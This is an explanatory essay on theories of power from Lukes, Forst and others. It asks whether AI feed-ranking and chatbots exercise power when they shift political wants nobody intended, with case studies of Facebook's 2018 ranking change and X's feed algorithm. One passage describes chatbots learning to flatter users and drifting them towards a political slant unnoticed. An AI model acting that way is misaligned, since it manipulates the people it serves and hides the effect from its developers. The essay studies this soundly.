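# Does AI that shapes political wants without anyone intending it exercise power?

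## Power, its exercise and wants that nobody meant to shape

Preference shaping means changing what people want, rather than what they can do or know. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that rank posts or answer questions may shape political wants (the policies, parties, candidates and priorities that a person favours) even when nobody intends it. Suppose a regional news company tunes its app for clicks. Stories about burglaries and assaults draw more clicks than stories about the council budget, so the app shows more crime stories, and after a year many readers who had no strong view on sentencing want longer prison terms. Nobody at the company wanted that, and some of its engineers favour shorter terms. Did anyone exercise power over these readers?

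One reason to say yes comes from republican political theory, which understands liberty as freedom from unaccountable power. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this idea to digital advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence people's thinking without their awareness and over which those people have little control. This objection applies whether or not anyone intends the influence. An older tradition ties power to someone's will. Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects", a definition discussed by the political theorist Steven Lukes in *Power* (2005). By that definition, the news company had power over its click figures but not over its readers' views on prison.

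### Having power and using it

"Power to" is the ability to bring something about, and "power over" is that ability when it affects other people. Lukes treats power over as one kind of power to, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) records dissenters, among them Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg, who think the two concepts are too different for a single account. The news company plainly has the power to raise clicks, but it is less clear whether it has power over its readers, partly because Lukes reserves that phrase for an ability to constrain people's choices and so secure their compliance. Readers who come to favor longer sentences are not complying with anyone. A looser sense, in which the ability to change other people's wants counts as power over them, fits the case better.

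Someone can hold power without exercising it, like a judge who could impose a heavy sentence but never has. Lukes warns of two mistakes. Some political scientists equate power with its observed uses and count who wins. Others equate it with resources, but the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and still did not get its way. The second mistake is the tempting one with AI. An app on two million phones is a resource, but whether its owner could use it to move opinion on prisons in a chosen direction is an empirical question. A company may accidentally cause a change that it could not have produced on purpose.

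Effects also differ in whether whoever produced them intended them, foresaw them or could have foreseen them. The news company intended more clicks. If an analyst had warned that reading many crime stories hardens attitudes, the company would have foreseen the change in its readers without aiming at it. If no one had warned the company but a cheap reader survey would have revealed the change, the effect was foreseeable. Lukes counts some unintended effects as instances of power, so long as they were foreseeable. These include the effects of pollsters who sway an election by publishing their figures, and of firms whose investment decisions close off opportunities for strangers.

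### Three dimensions of power

Robert Dahl, whose work set off the modern debate, wanted to study power by observing it. In New Haven in the 1950s, he examined decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. He recorded whose proposals passed and who vetoed other people's proposals, then tallied each participant's successes and defeats. Different people won in different areas, so he found no single ruling elite. In this first dimension, power means prevailing in an open conflict.

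Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that such a tally leaves out the fights that never take place. They argued that a group also has power when it keeps a conflict off the political agenda, and that it may do so "consciously or unconsciously". But they still required a grievance, and held that an investigator who can find nobody complaining, in public or in private, must presume that people agree.

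Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana shows how little a powerful body may need to do. East Chicago, which had several steel firms, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary was equally polluted but didn't act until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and for years its reputation alone kept the subject from coming up. When campaigners pressed the company, its executives agreed that pollution was terrible and did nothing either way. Lukes places the case on the border of the second and third dimensions of power.

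Lukes added a third dimension of power, which covers cases where people have no grievance because power has formed the desires and beliefs from which a grievance would have come. He calls it the supreme exercise of power to get people to have the desires one wants them to have. The news app fits only part of that description, because its readers have new desires and no complaint, but nobody wanted them to have those desires. Elsewhere in the same argument, Lukes relaxes the requirement of intent. He proposes to speak of individuals, groups and institutions exercising power "whether consciously or not" because, he says, people who talk of "exercising" power usually assume intent, and students of power need not accept that assumption.

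Lukes also changed his mind about harm. In 1974 he held that one party exercises power over another by affecting it in a way that goes against its interests. Applying this to the app would require showing that wanting longer prison sentences, or getting them, is bad for the readers. Lukes identifies people's real interests by asking what they would choose if they were free of the power in question. That test is awkward here, because a reader without the app would have got crime news from another source with its own slant.

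In the 2005 edition he called the old definition a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use, and because a powerful person can serve the interests of others, as a good teacher does. His revised definition makes power an agent's ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering the agent's own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse. Only domination, which is one kind of power, now requires harm. A feed that left its readers more generous towards their neighbours would therefore raise the same question as one that left them harsher.

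In the revision, Lukes still uses interests to judge which effects are significant. This causes trouble when the effect is a change in wants. If a person's interests are just their preferences, longer prison sentences serve the interests of a reader who has come to want them, so the change in wants also changes the standard used to judge it. Lukes describes two alternatives that avoid this problem, one based on basic needs such as health and security and one based on what makes a life worthwhile. Both require the observer to take sides on contested questions of value.

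Critics have asked whether Lukes's 1974 argument still holds under his new definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the change significant, since Lukes had earlier objected that defining power as an ability hides the conflict between those who have power and those subject to it. Peter Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, agrees that the old concept was flawed but argues that admitting this undermines Lukes's case. He adds that Lukes could rescue the case by accepting that his subject was never power. On this view, what happened to the news app's readers could be politically serious without being an instance of power.

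### How training can change wants that no one put in the objective

Optimization is the automatic adjustment of a system so that it scores higher on a chosen measure, its objective. For a feed, the measure is usually some form of engagement, meaning recorded user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. The news company logs which stories it shows to which readers and what they click. Training adjusts the numbers inside the ranking system, a little at a time, until its predictions match the log as closely as they can. When a reader opens the app, the system estimates the chance that the reader will click each available story and puts the most likely first. A burglary story with a 6 per cent chance of a click therefore appears above a budget story with a 2 per cent chance. Engineers may also run two versions of the system on different groups of readers and keep whichever earns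 more clicks.

No quantity in this procedure represents what readers think about prisons, but their views can still shift. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains that commercial recommenders target behaviour, and that behaviour and preferences affect each other. For example, a reader clicks on a few crime stories out of curiosity, sees forty more over the next month, grows more fearful and clicks more readily. The company retrains the system on those clicks, and the feed shows even more crime stories. Franklin and colleagues describe this as a runaway feedback loop. Their paper is a call for research, and its definition of preference includes any sense of liking or disliking, so it makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that any feed has changed how people vote.

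It also matters whether the change in wants helps to explain why the system behaves in the way that caused it. Suppose that frightened readers click more and that the engineers compare versions of the system over several months. A version that frightens readers will then get more clicks and win the comparison. The change in wants is a selected effect, because it helps to explain why training arrived at that behaviour. Now suppose that the engineers choose between versions on a single day's clicks, before anyone's opinions have had time to change. The change in wants is then a side effect, because it does not help to explain why the winning version won. Nobody intended the change in either case, but in the selected case the company gets more clicks because its readers have changed.

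Something similar can happen with chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. They then train it to produce the kinds of replies that people prefer when comparing two, using either people's own ratings or a second model that imitates them. Raters may favour answers that sound confident or flatter the person asking, and the model may pick up a political slant from the text or the raters even if no instruction mentioned politics. Someone who consults the chatbot about crime policy every few weeks could drift towards that slant, and the scores that developers track would not show it.

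### What has to be settled

Whether the news company exercised power depends on whether the app changed what its readers want, whether power requires someone to have intended that change, who (if anyone) could have acted differently, and what calling it power would imply about responsibility.

A survey of the app's readers isn't enough to show that it affected their wants, since people who already fear crime may be the ones who install it. Lukes says that anyone who alleges an exercise of power must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must explain the mechanism. Crenson used East Chicago as a comparison. The news company could create its own by giving some readers, chosen at random, a feed in chronological order. Even then, local television might have been pushing opinion the same way. If either influence would have been enough, neither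 alone made the difference, but Lukes is willing to say that both exercised power in what he calls the operative sense.

The most detailed recent argument against Russell's restriction of exercised power to intended effects is Arash Abizadeh's *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025), which also attributes that restriction to John Searle and Rainer Forst. Abizadeh requires only that the agent in some way favour the outcome and bring it about through intentional actions, and that the favouring help to explain why the agent acted. An outcome that the agent regrets can still qualify if it belongs to a package that the agent prefers on balance, provided the agent also favours being the one whose actions take effect. His examples include members of the upper classes who foreseeably help to perpetuate poverty and carry on, although they would rather not perpetuate it.

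News managers who knew that opinion was hardening and disliked it, but accepted it for the sake of clicks, would come close to that. Managers who had no idea are harder to classify. Abizadeh describes a devout tyrant who cares only about carrying out his religious adviser's directives and never considers what they do to his subjects. Abizadeh says the tyrant still exercises immense power over them, because he favours the efficacy of his own rule. Whether the managers exercised power therefore depends largely on whether they favoured having an effect on their readers or only favoured the revenue, and a company's records may not show which.

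Asking who could have done otherwise requires distinguishing agents from structure. An agent is a person, organised group or other entity that can act and could act otherwise; structure is the lasting set of rules, roles, incentives and expectations within which agents act. Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The managers could have ordered stories by time. A junior engineer probably could not have made that choice, and a reader who ignored crime stories would have changed little beyond one feed. It is debatable whether the ranking system itself could have done otherwise in any sense that matters. And if every rival app ranks by clicks and would have taken the readers of any company that stopped, the explanation lies less with the managers and more with the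 market. Lukes accepts that agents always work within such limits, but holds that there would be no place for power if structure determined everything.

The implications for responsibility depend on why someone is asking about power. Morriss, in a book that Lukes builds on, finds three contexts in which people need a concept of power, including the practical and the moral. In the practical context, they want to know who can help or hurt them. Brian Barry's example is that the powerful people in a society must include those the CIA would want to bribe. A party strategist looking at the news app has this practical interest. The strategist cares whether the effect is dependable and who controls the settings, but hardly cares whether anyone intended it the first time. In the moral context, people assign praise and blame, and a lack of power excuses people from blame. Intention and foresight matter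 much more in this context.

In the evaluative context, we judge a whole society by whether its citizens can meet their own needs and are free from the power of others. Morriss thinks a society can be condemned because its arrangements leave people powerless, even if no one intended or foresaw the harm. Lukes partly agrees, and warns against the "paranoid fallacy" of assuming that whenever someone is powerless, someone else is dominating them. But he denies that the moral and evaluative contexts separate so cleanly. When ordinary people cannot find decent housing in a large city, the cause may be the uncoordinated choices of thousands of buyers, lenders and planners. Lukes would still call politicians powerful if they could remedy the shortage and do not.

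Clarissa Hayward's reply to Lukes, *On Power and Responsibility* (2006), distinguishes moral responsibility, which is liability to praise or blame, from political responsibility, which is a duty to answer for an outcome or help to change it, with or without fault. Hayward argues that people whose actions helped to produce a relation of domination have an obligation to try to understand and change it, even if no identifiable agent is morally responsible for creating it. If the news app's influence over its readers amounts to domination, that obligation would fall on the managers and engineers, and perhaps on the readers whose clicks trained the system.

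## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and what a company could have known

Something similar to the news app example happened at Facebook. In January 2018 the company changed which posts appeared first in its News Feed, the personalised stream users see when they open the site. By April 2019 political parties had told its researchers that the change was pushing them to post more negative material. Nobody at Facebook had intended to make European politics more negative. But some staff knew about the parties' complaints and proposed remedies, so the case tests whether ignorance, or partial ignorance, keeps an effect from counting as an exercise of power.

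### A score for "meaningful" interaction

Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and rank them higher. Posts from friends and family would take space from those by publishers and businesses. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave as the reason that watching video or reading news was too often "just a passive experience" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2018).

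The company also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Time spent on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had told the public to expect, but tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments and had mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

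Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like gave a post one point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation gave it five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP gave it 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The feed favoured posts likely to get the most interaction.

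A post that started an argument could score very well on this measure. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or quarrelling about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes before multipliers. Quarrels and friendly exchanges had the same point values. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 per cent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's own data scientists took up the complaint, warning colleagues of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news and blaming the heavy weight that the ranking gave to reshared material.

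Some later coverage focused on the angry-face emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus 2021, The Washington Post) reported that from 2017 the ranking had counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", and that Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* proposed a headline about "unintended consequences" instead of the Post's. The emoji weights are therefore poor evidence that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier users. The much larger weights on comments and reshares fit the parties' complaints better.

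### What the parties told Facebook

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent, which it attributed to the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks but eventually used them because they worked. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. According to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz saw, some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

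The claim about policy positions is the most serious, because it concerns what parties offered voters as well as their tone. It is also hard to check, since the documents do not name the parties. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and people who post attacks have some reason to blame the platform for them. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose 43 per cent over 15 months. This is also weak evidence about the ranking change, because those months followed the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking.

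The evidence that voters' own wants changed is even weaker. Hagey and Horwitz report no measure of which policies, parties or candidates Polish or Spanish voters favoured before and after the change. A voter who saw more attacks might have come to dislike the party under attack or the party making the attacks, or might have scrolled past. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse, but people can dislike a feed without changing their political views. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The ranking could still have made those divisions worse, but rising hostility after 2018 would not by itself show that it had.

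It is also unclear whether the parties' wants changed. The Spanish staff who tried to avoid attacks wanted reach, and the ranking had made attacks an easier way to get it. They had not come to want nastier politics. Facebook had changed what they could achieve with a given post, which is different from shaping their preferences. Any effect on political wants came later, among the voters who read the new posts and heard the new positions.

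### The fixes and the company's reply

The same month as the report on the parties, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. His colleagues later examined a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on or share it. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

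Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content.

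Facebook did act on what it knew. In 2020 it applied a fix to the category of content closest to politics, though Zuckerberg resisted extending it to other categories. The fix dealt only with predicted activity further along a chain of reshares, so a party could presumably still gain reach by provoking its own followers to comment. Hagey and Horwitz do not report whether any party became less negative afterwards.

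Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied for the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*. He rejected the charge that Facebook ignores research when the findings are inconvenient, and argued that some proposed fixes would do more harm than the problem. He said little about the 2018 change itself. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed it more directly, telling the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook employed a team to catch them. His remark suggests that the company expected some exploitation, though not necessarily this kind. However, he made it in 2021, after he had seen the results.

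### Does power require intention?

Russell defined power as the production of intended effects. By that definition, Facebook had some power over the number of comments, which it had set out to raise, but none over the tone of Polish campaigning. The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". This leads to the same conclusion, because Facebook's leaders had no will concerning Polish campaign posts that anyone could have resisted.

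The political philosopher Rainer Forst defends a newer version of the requirement in *Noumenal Power* (2015). He holds that power works through reasons. One agent has power over another if it can move the other to think or do something they otherwise would not have. "Noumenal" here means only that the effect takes place in thought. A threat, a lie and a good argument can all be exercises of power, because each gives someone what they take to be a reason. Forst adds that the effect must correspond to the intentions of whoever produces it. If it is just a side effect, he calls it influence.

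Facebook fits the first part of this account closely. The ranking showed posts attacking opponents to more people, which gave party staff a reason to write them, and they did. Only the condition about intention keeps this from counting as power.

There is a case for keeping that condition. A novelist whose villain happens to put readers off a political party has affected their wants, but it would be strange to credit the novelist with power over them. The effect was an accident, and the novelist may not know how to repeat it. In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Pablo Gilabert argues on practical grounds that a concept of power has to focus on the intentional agency of those who hold it, because the concept should help people work out what agents can and should do. He widens Forst's account to cover physical force and allows that someone can wield power unconsciously, but he treats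 the unintended effects of power as a separate subject for inquiry.

Besch (2021), in *Is Power Noumenal in Nature?*, points out that Forst's statements about power do not obviously cover the same cases. The main definition requires only a capacity to change what others think or do, while other passages require the influence to be intentional. Facebook had power over the parties by the main definition but not by the stricter one. Besch's counterexample concerns the people subject to power, who can comply by failing to do something, without intending anything. Voters who stop pressing a demand because it has dropped out of their feeds might be an example.

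Lukes objected that people can secure compliance without exercising power. A bureaucrat may not have to do anything, because others defer to his status or guess what he would want. Forst (2018), in *Noumenal power revisited*, replies that the bureaucrat exercises power if he knows others will defer to him and intends them to. If he is unaware of their deference, he has power and produces effects but does not exercise it. Forst also loosens his condition here, so that an effect now counts as an exercise of power if the agent intended it or "knowingly accepted" it.

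Facebook's executives would meet the looser condition if they knew that the ranking was making parties more negative and kept it for the sake of engagement, because they would have knowingly accepted the result. This would be an exercise of power under Forst's account, as it would under theories that don't require intention. The theories still disagree about effects that nobody at the company knew about.

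### Lukes's test for unknown effects

Lukes discusses those effects in the part of *Power* that deals with unconscious exercises of power. People can be unaware of their real motives, as in Freud's cases, of how others interpret what they do, or of the consequences of their actions. Hidden motives are hard to establish, but that difficulty is old and not peculiar to power. Lukes sees no special problem in ignorance of other people's interpretations. But he finds ignorance of consequences a hard case, particularly when nobody could have expected the agent to know them.

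Lukes's first example is a drug company that sells a dangerous drug without its scientists and managers knowing about the danger. He says the company still exercises power of life and death over the public, because its staff could have taken steps to find out. He compares it with the cigarette companies before anyone supposed that smoking might be harmful. They too were causing deaths, but Lukes thinks it would be pointless to say that they were exercising that power, since the knowledge was not available to them.

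The contrast explains why Lukes counts unintended effects only if they were foreseeable. His pollsters meet that condition because they can expect voters to read polls. He admits that when an unintended effect frustrates the agent's own aims, it may show that the agent lacks power to control events. Facebook said it wanted to bring people closer together, so angrier politics might look like a sign that it lacked power. Lukes answers that people who are able to help or harm others' interests can still be accountable when they fail to notice or attend to what they are doing.

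Foreseeability is part of the test because Lukes thinks that to say someone exercised power is to hold them wholly or partly responsible for certain consequences. That makes sense only if they could have acted differently and, if they were unaware of the consequences, could have discovered them. If the agent is a group, its members must have been able to organise themselves to act differently. Lukes finds the same idea in the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who distinguished power from fate and used the word fate for events that no group controls. To count as controlling events, a group had to be small enough to identify, strong enough to make decisions that matter and well enough placed to foresee the results. Facebook's leaders were easy to identify and could change the ranking, so whether the parties' turn was fate in Mills's sense depends on whether those leaders could have foreseen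 it. Morriss rejects the link between power and responsibility, and Hayward wants structures to count as well as agents, but the test still gives an answer about Facebook.

### Facebook before the launch

Facebook had some warning before January 2018. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* reports that when the company raised the value of emoji reactions in 2017, an employee worried that controversial posts would gain on agreeable ones, and that the change might "inadvertently" let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In his announcement, Mosseri expected some people to goad users into commenting and promised to demote posts that did so. Barrett (2025), in *In New Book, Nick Clegg Can't Stop Spinning Meta*, writes that by 2018 it was becoming evident that platforms like Facebook could worsen the spread of divisive falsehoods.

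But James Barnes, an employee who left in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had hoped to bring people together, and that its platform had grown too complex for the company to understand how the change might backfire.

Both accounts can be right, because the answer depends on how specifically one describes the effect. Anyone who read the employee's warning could have predicted that posts which start arguments would spread further. It was easy to infer from this that publishers and parties would write more of them, and Mosseri had partly drawn that inference. Nobody could have predicted that one Polish party's posts would go from 50 to 80 per cent negative. A change in the policies voters wanted was at most a possibility worth checking. Lukes doesn't say how precise the foresight has to be. His drug company example doesn't require an answer, since the company only had to discover that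 the drug was dangerous.

The company's usual methods would probably have missed the parties' response. Engineers can test a new ranking on a small share of users and compare their behavior with everyone else's. But a party writes the same posts for all its followers, and has little reason to change them until the new ranking reaches most of its audience. Facebook would have had to ask party staff how they would react, as its researchers did the following year, or launch the ranking in one country first and watch what parties did. Neither would have been very expensive. On Lukes's test, there is a fair case that Facebook exercised power from the start over what parties posted, and a much weaker case that it exercised power over what voters wanted, even if their wants did change.

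### After the warnings

By the end of April 2019, Facebook's researchers had written down the effect on the parties and heard several of them confirm it, so the effect was now known and not just foreseeable. If the company kept the ranking while fully aware of the effect, both Lukes and Forst would say that the company exercised power over the parties.

It is less obvious that "the company" knew. Two researchers knew, and so did whoever read their report. The first briefing of Zuckerberg that Hagey and Horwitz describe took place a year later and concerned false and divisive content in general. In a large company, one department can make a decision without knowing what another has found. Forst's condition is hard to apply here because he does not say whose knowledge counts as the group's. Lukes's condition is easier to apply because he asks whether the group's members could have organised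 themselves to act differently, and sending a report to the people who control the ranking would have taken little organisation.

The effect on voters needs a separate test. Nothing in the leaked material suggests that anyone at Facebook knew of any change in what voters wanted. But the parties had told the researchers that they feared long-term effects on democracy, which gave Facebook a reason to investigate, and it had staff who knew how to run surveys and experiments. From then on, its ignorance about voters was what Lukes calls remediable. If the ranking did change what voters wanted, Lukes would count that as an exercise of power by Facebook. Forst would call it influence unless someone in charge had known of the change and accepted it.

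### With a fix on the table

Facebook learned little about the parties from the proposals of 2019 and 2020, but they made it easier to say what the company could have done instead. Even before then, it could have gone back to the 2017 ranking, though that would have meant giving up a change that was helping the business.

For Lukes, a failure to act can be an exercise of power, provided one can say what acting would have brought about. U.S. Steel's silence in Gary met that condition because neighbouring East Chicago had acted. Zuckerberg's decision in April 2020 not to extend the fix met it for false content, because Facebook's own tests had indicated what extending the fix would do. The tests did not measure how negative parties were or what voters wanted. The decision is therefore good evidence that he used power over the spread of false content, but only indirect evidence about anything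 else.

Clegg's defence, that the drawbacks of some fixes outweigh their benefits, bears on whether Facebook's decision was justified. He may have been right about this fix, but a justified decision can still be an exercise of power, and Lukes's revised definition no longer requires that power do harm. If the drawbacks did outweigh the benefits, Facebook deserves less blame, but it still chose among options that affected billions of people. The condition that Stepanov recorded shows that one drawback Zuckerberg had in mind was a loss of the interactions that the ranking was meant to produce.

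### How much should a company have to find out?

Lukes excuses ignorance only when the agent could not have found out, and he concedes that applying this test takes historical judgement about what people at the time were able to think of. Early cigarette makers can be excused on this basis because nobody yet had the relevant suspicion. Facebook is harder to excuse, because by 2018 plenty of people had the suspicion and knew roughly how to investigate it. A study of voters would have had to give randomly chosen users in several countries a different ranking for months and ask them repeatedly about policies and parties. Facebook had nearly three billion users and took in $86 billion in 2020, so it could have paid for this study and many others. But if "could have found out" means that the research was possible at any price, ignorance excuses almost nothing a rich company does, while a small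 discussion forum that caused the same change would be excused because it couldn't pay for the research.

The natural way to repair the test is to ask what a reasonable effort would have uncovered, but this may make the argument circular. Lukes wants to locate power in order to assign responsibility. The repaired test requires deciding how much research Facebook owed before deciding whether it exercised power, and how much it owed is already a question about responsibility. Two people could agree about every memo and still disagree about whether Facebook had exercised power, only because they disagreed about how much research it should have done. Lukes would accept that disagreement, since he holds that reasonable people who agree on the facts can differ about where power lies.

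A company's duty to investigate arises before the outcome, and it can rest on things known in advance, such as how many people a change will reach, what warnings the company has received, how much work checking would take and how hard the change would be to undo. Whether the company is responsible for the outcome is a further judgement. By these standards, Facebook had a duty to ask the parties some questions before the launch, because it had been warned in 2017 and asking would have taken little effort. It owed voters a serious study only once the parties had reported what was happening. These standards don't presuppose the conclusion, but they are still loose. Legal duties to assess foreseeable effects, like those in European law, can make them firmer.

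Lukes's test is vague, but it works better than Forst's for a company that prefers not to look into its effects. Geek News Central's *Facebook Executives Dismissed Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes an internal effort to understand how the platform shaped its users' behaviour. Zuckerberg and other senior executives "largely shelved the basic research". In the investigation itself, The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), the campaigner Eli Pariser recalled a period of sincere soul-searching at Facebook after 2016, which began to fade after March 2018. If exercising power requires knowingly accepting the effect, as it does on Forst's test, executives who shelve research become less likely to count as exercising power over their users' wants. On Lukes's test,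 shelving the research makes no difference, because what they could have learned still counts.

Clegg defended the research, writing that it would be alarming if Facebook did none. In a contribution to The Wall Street Journal's *How to Fix Social Media*, the company said it did this research because the industry was young and its impact "isn't always clear." The documents that embarrassed Facebook existed only because it had employed people to write them. A rule based only on what a company knew would therefore be harder on Facebook than on a rival that had done no such research. Lukes's rule treats the two alike if they had the same warnings and the same means of finding out.

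It gives no guidance on when a company may stop looking. Facebook might have studied voters for six months, found nothing and stopped, while the voters' wants shifted slowly over three years. Whether that ignorance would have been remediable depends on whether anyone had reason in 2019 to expect such a slow effect.

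## X's algorithmic feed and power as an ability

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which seven weeks of algorithmic ranking on X, formerly Twitter, moved some American users' political opinions to the right. The evidence about Facebook is weaker, because nobody has shown that its ranking change altered what voters wanted.

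The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X wanted that, or whether anyone there could have brought it about on purpose. The second question matters most to Peter Morriss, who thinks of power as an ability.

### Seven weeks on one feed or the other

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The "Following" tab showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The default "For you" tab used an algorithm that moved some of those posts up, hid others and added posts from accounts they did not follow. For a study conducted independently of X, the survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers asked them about their politics, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After an average of seven weeks and a day, 4,965 participants answered a second survey.

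About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the random assignment produced two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one. Comparing those who switched with those who did not within each group gives separate estimates of the effects of turning the algorithm on and off. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

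| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

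All four changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, turning the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations to the right (margin of error 0.04 to 0.21). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually spread, so this is a small shift, though it took only seven weeks. People's party loyalties and their feelings about the other party did not change. Nearly all the movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

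Only the first row of the table is strictly about political wants. Someone who moves immigration up their list of priorities wants something different from politics, even if their position on immigration stays the same. Opinions of a prosecution or a foreign president are judgements, which may or may not lead someone to want a different policy.

### Why turning the algorithm off made no difference

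The researchers offered participants a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts they would see under the algorithmic and chronological settings. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. With the algorithm on, conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent of the feed and liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent, so liberal posts were still almost twice as common. The mix of accounts changed more. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent of the feed, while those from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

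The algorithm showed people more activists from both camps, but the participants who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, while following liberal accounts and news outlets at the same rate as before. This affected what they saw later, because the "Following" tab shows posts from the accounts a user follows. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

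Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain the asymmetry. Someone who has spent years on the algorithmic feed has already followed accounts it suggested, and those accounts still fill the feed after the algorithm is turned off. The same explanation could apply to an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in 2023. Working with Meta, they replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. The users saw a substantially different mix of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on opinion, but the same result would also be expected if the algorithms had already influenced users' attitudes before the experiment.

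The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The claim that the algorithm's effects last depends on comparing two different groups of people, because nobody in the X experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained after statistical adjustments for these differences, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in personality, such as in how much they wanted to control what they saw. People who seek out a chronological feed may react more strongly when they lose it.

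*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality (2024)*, an audit that changed the X timelines of 243 users over three weeks, also found little effect on the attitudes they reported, although the news in their timelines changed quickly. It concludes that attitudes resist changes in ranking, but with so few users and so little time, it could easily have missed a shift of the size that Gauthier and colleagues found.

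### A tilt that Twitter could not explain

X's ranking favoured the right before Elon Musk bought the company. From June 2016, Twitter ran a permanent experiment on its users, which Huszár, Ktena and colleagues used to study politics in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Twitter randomly assigned 1 per cent of accounts to a control group without the personalised ranking and compared them with a further 4 per cent that had it. It randomly assigned new accounts to one group or the other on the day they opened.

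The researchers measured how much further politicians' tweets travelled among users with the ranking than among users without it. In six of the seven countries they studied, all except Germany, the ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Twitter published the result and said it did not know the cause.

The 2021 finding concerns reach and does not show that anyone's opinions changed. It also can't be compared with the 2023 figures to see whether the tilt grew under Musk, because the 2021 study counted only politicians' tweets and the later one counted posts of every kind. But it makes it less likely that the tilt began with an instruction from Musk. Popular posts did much better under the algorithm in 2023, so a system built to find engaging posts may have favoured conservative activists because many users engaged with them, though neither study tested this explanation.

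### Power as a disposition

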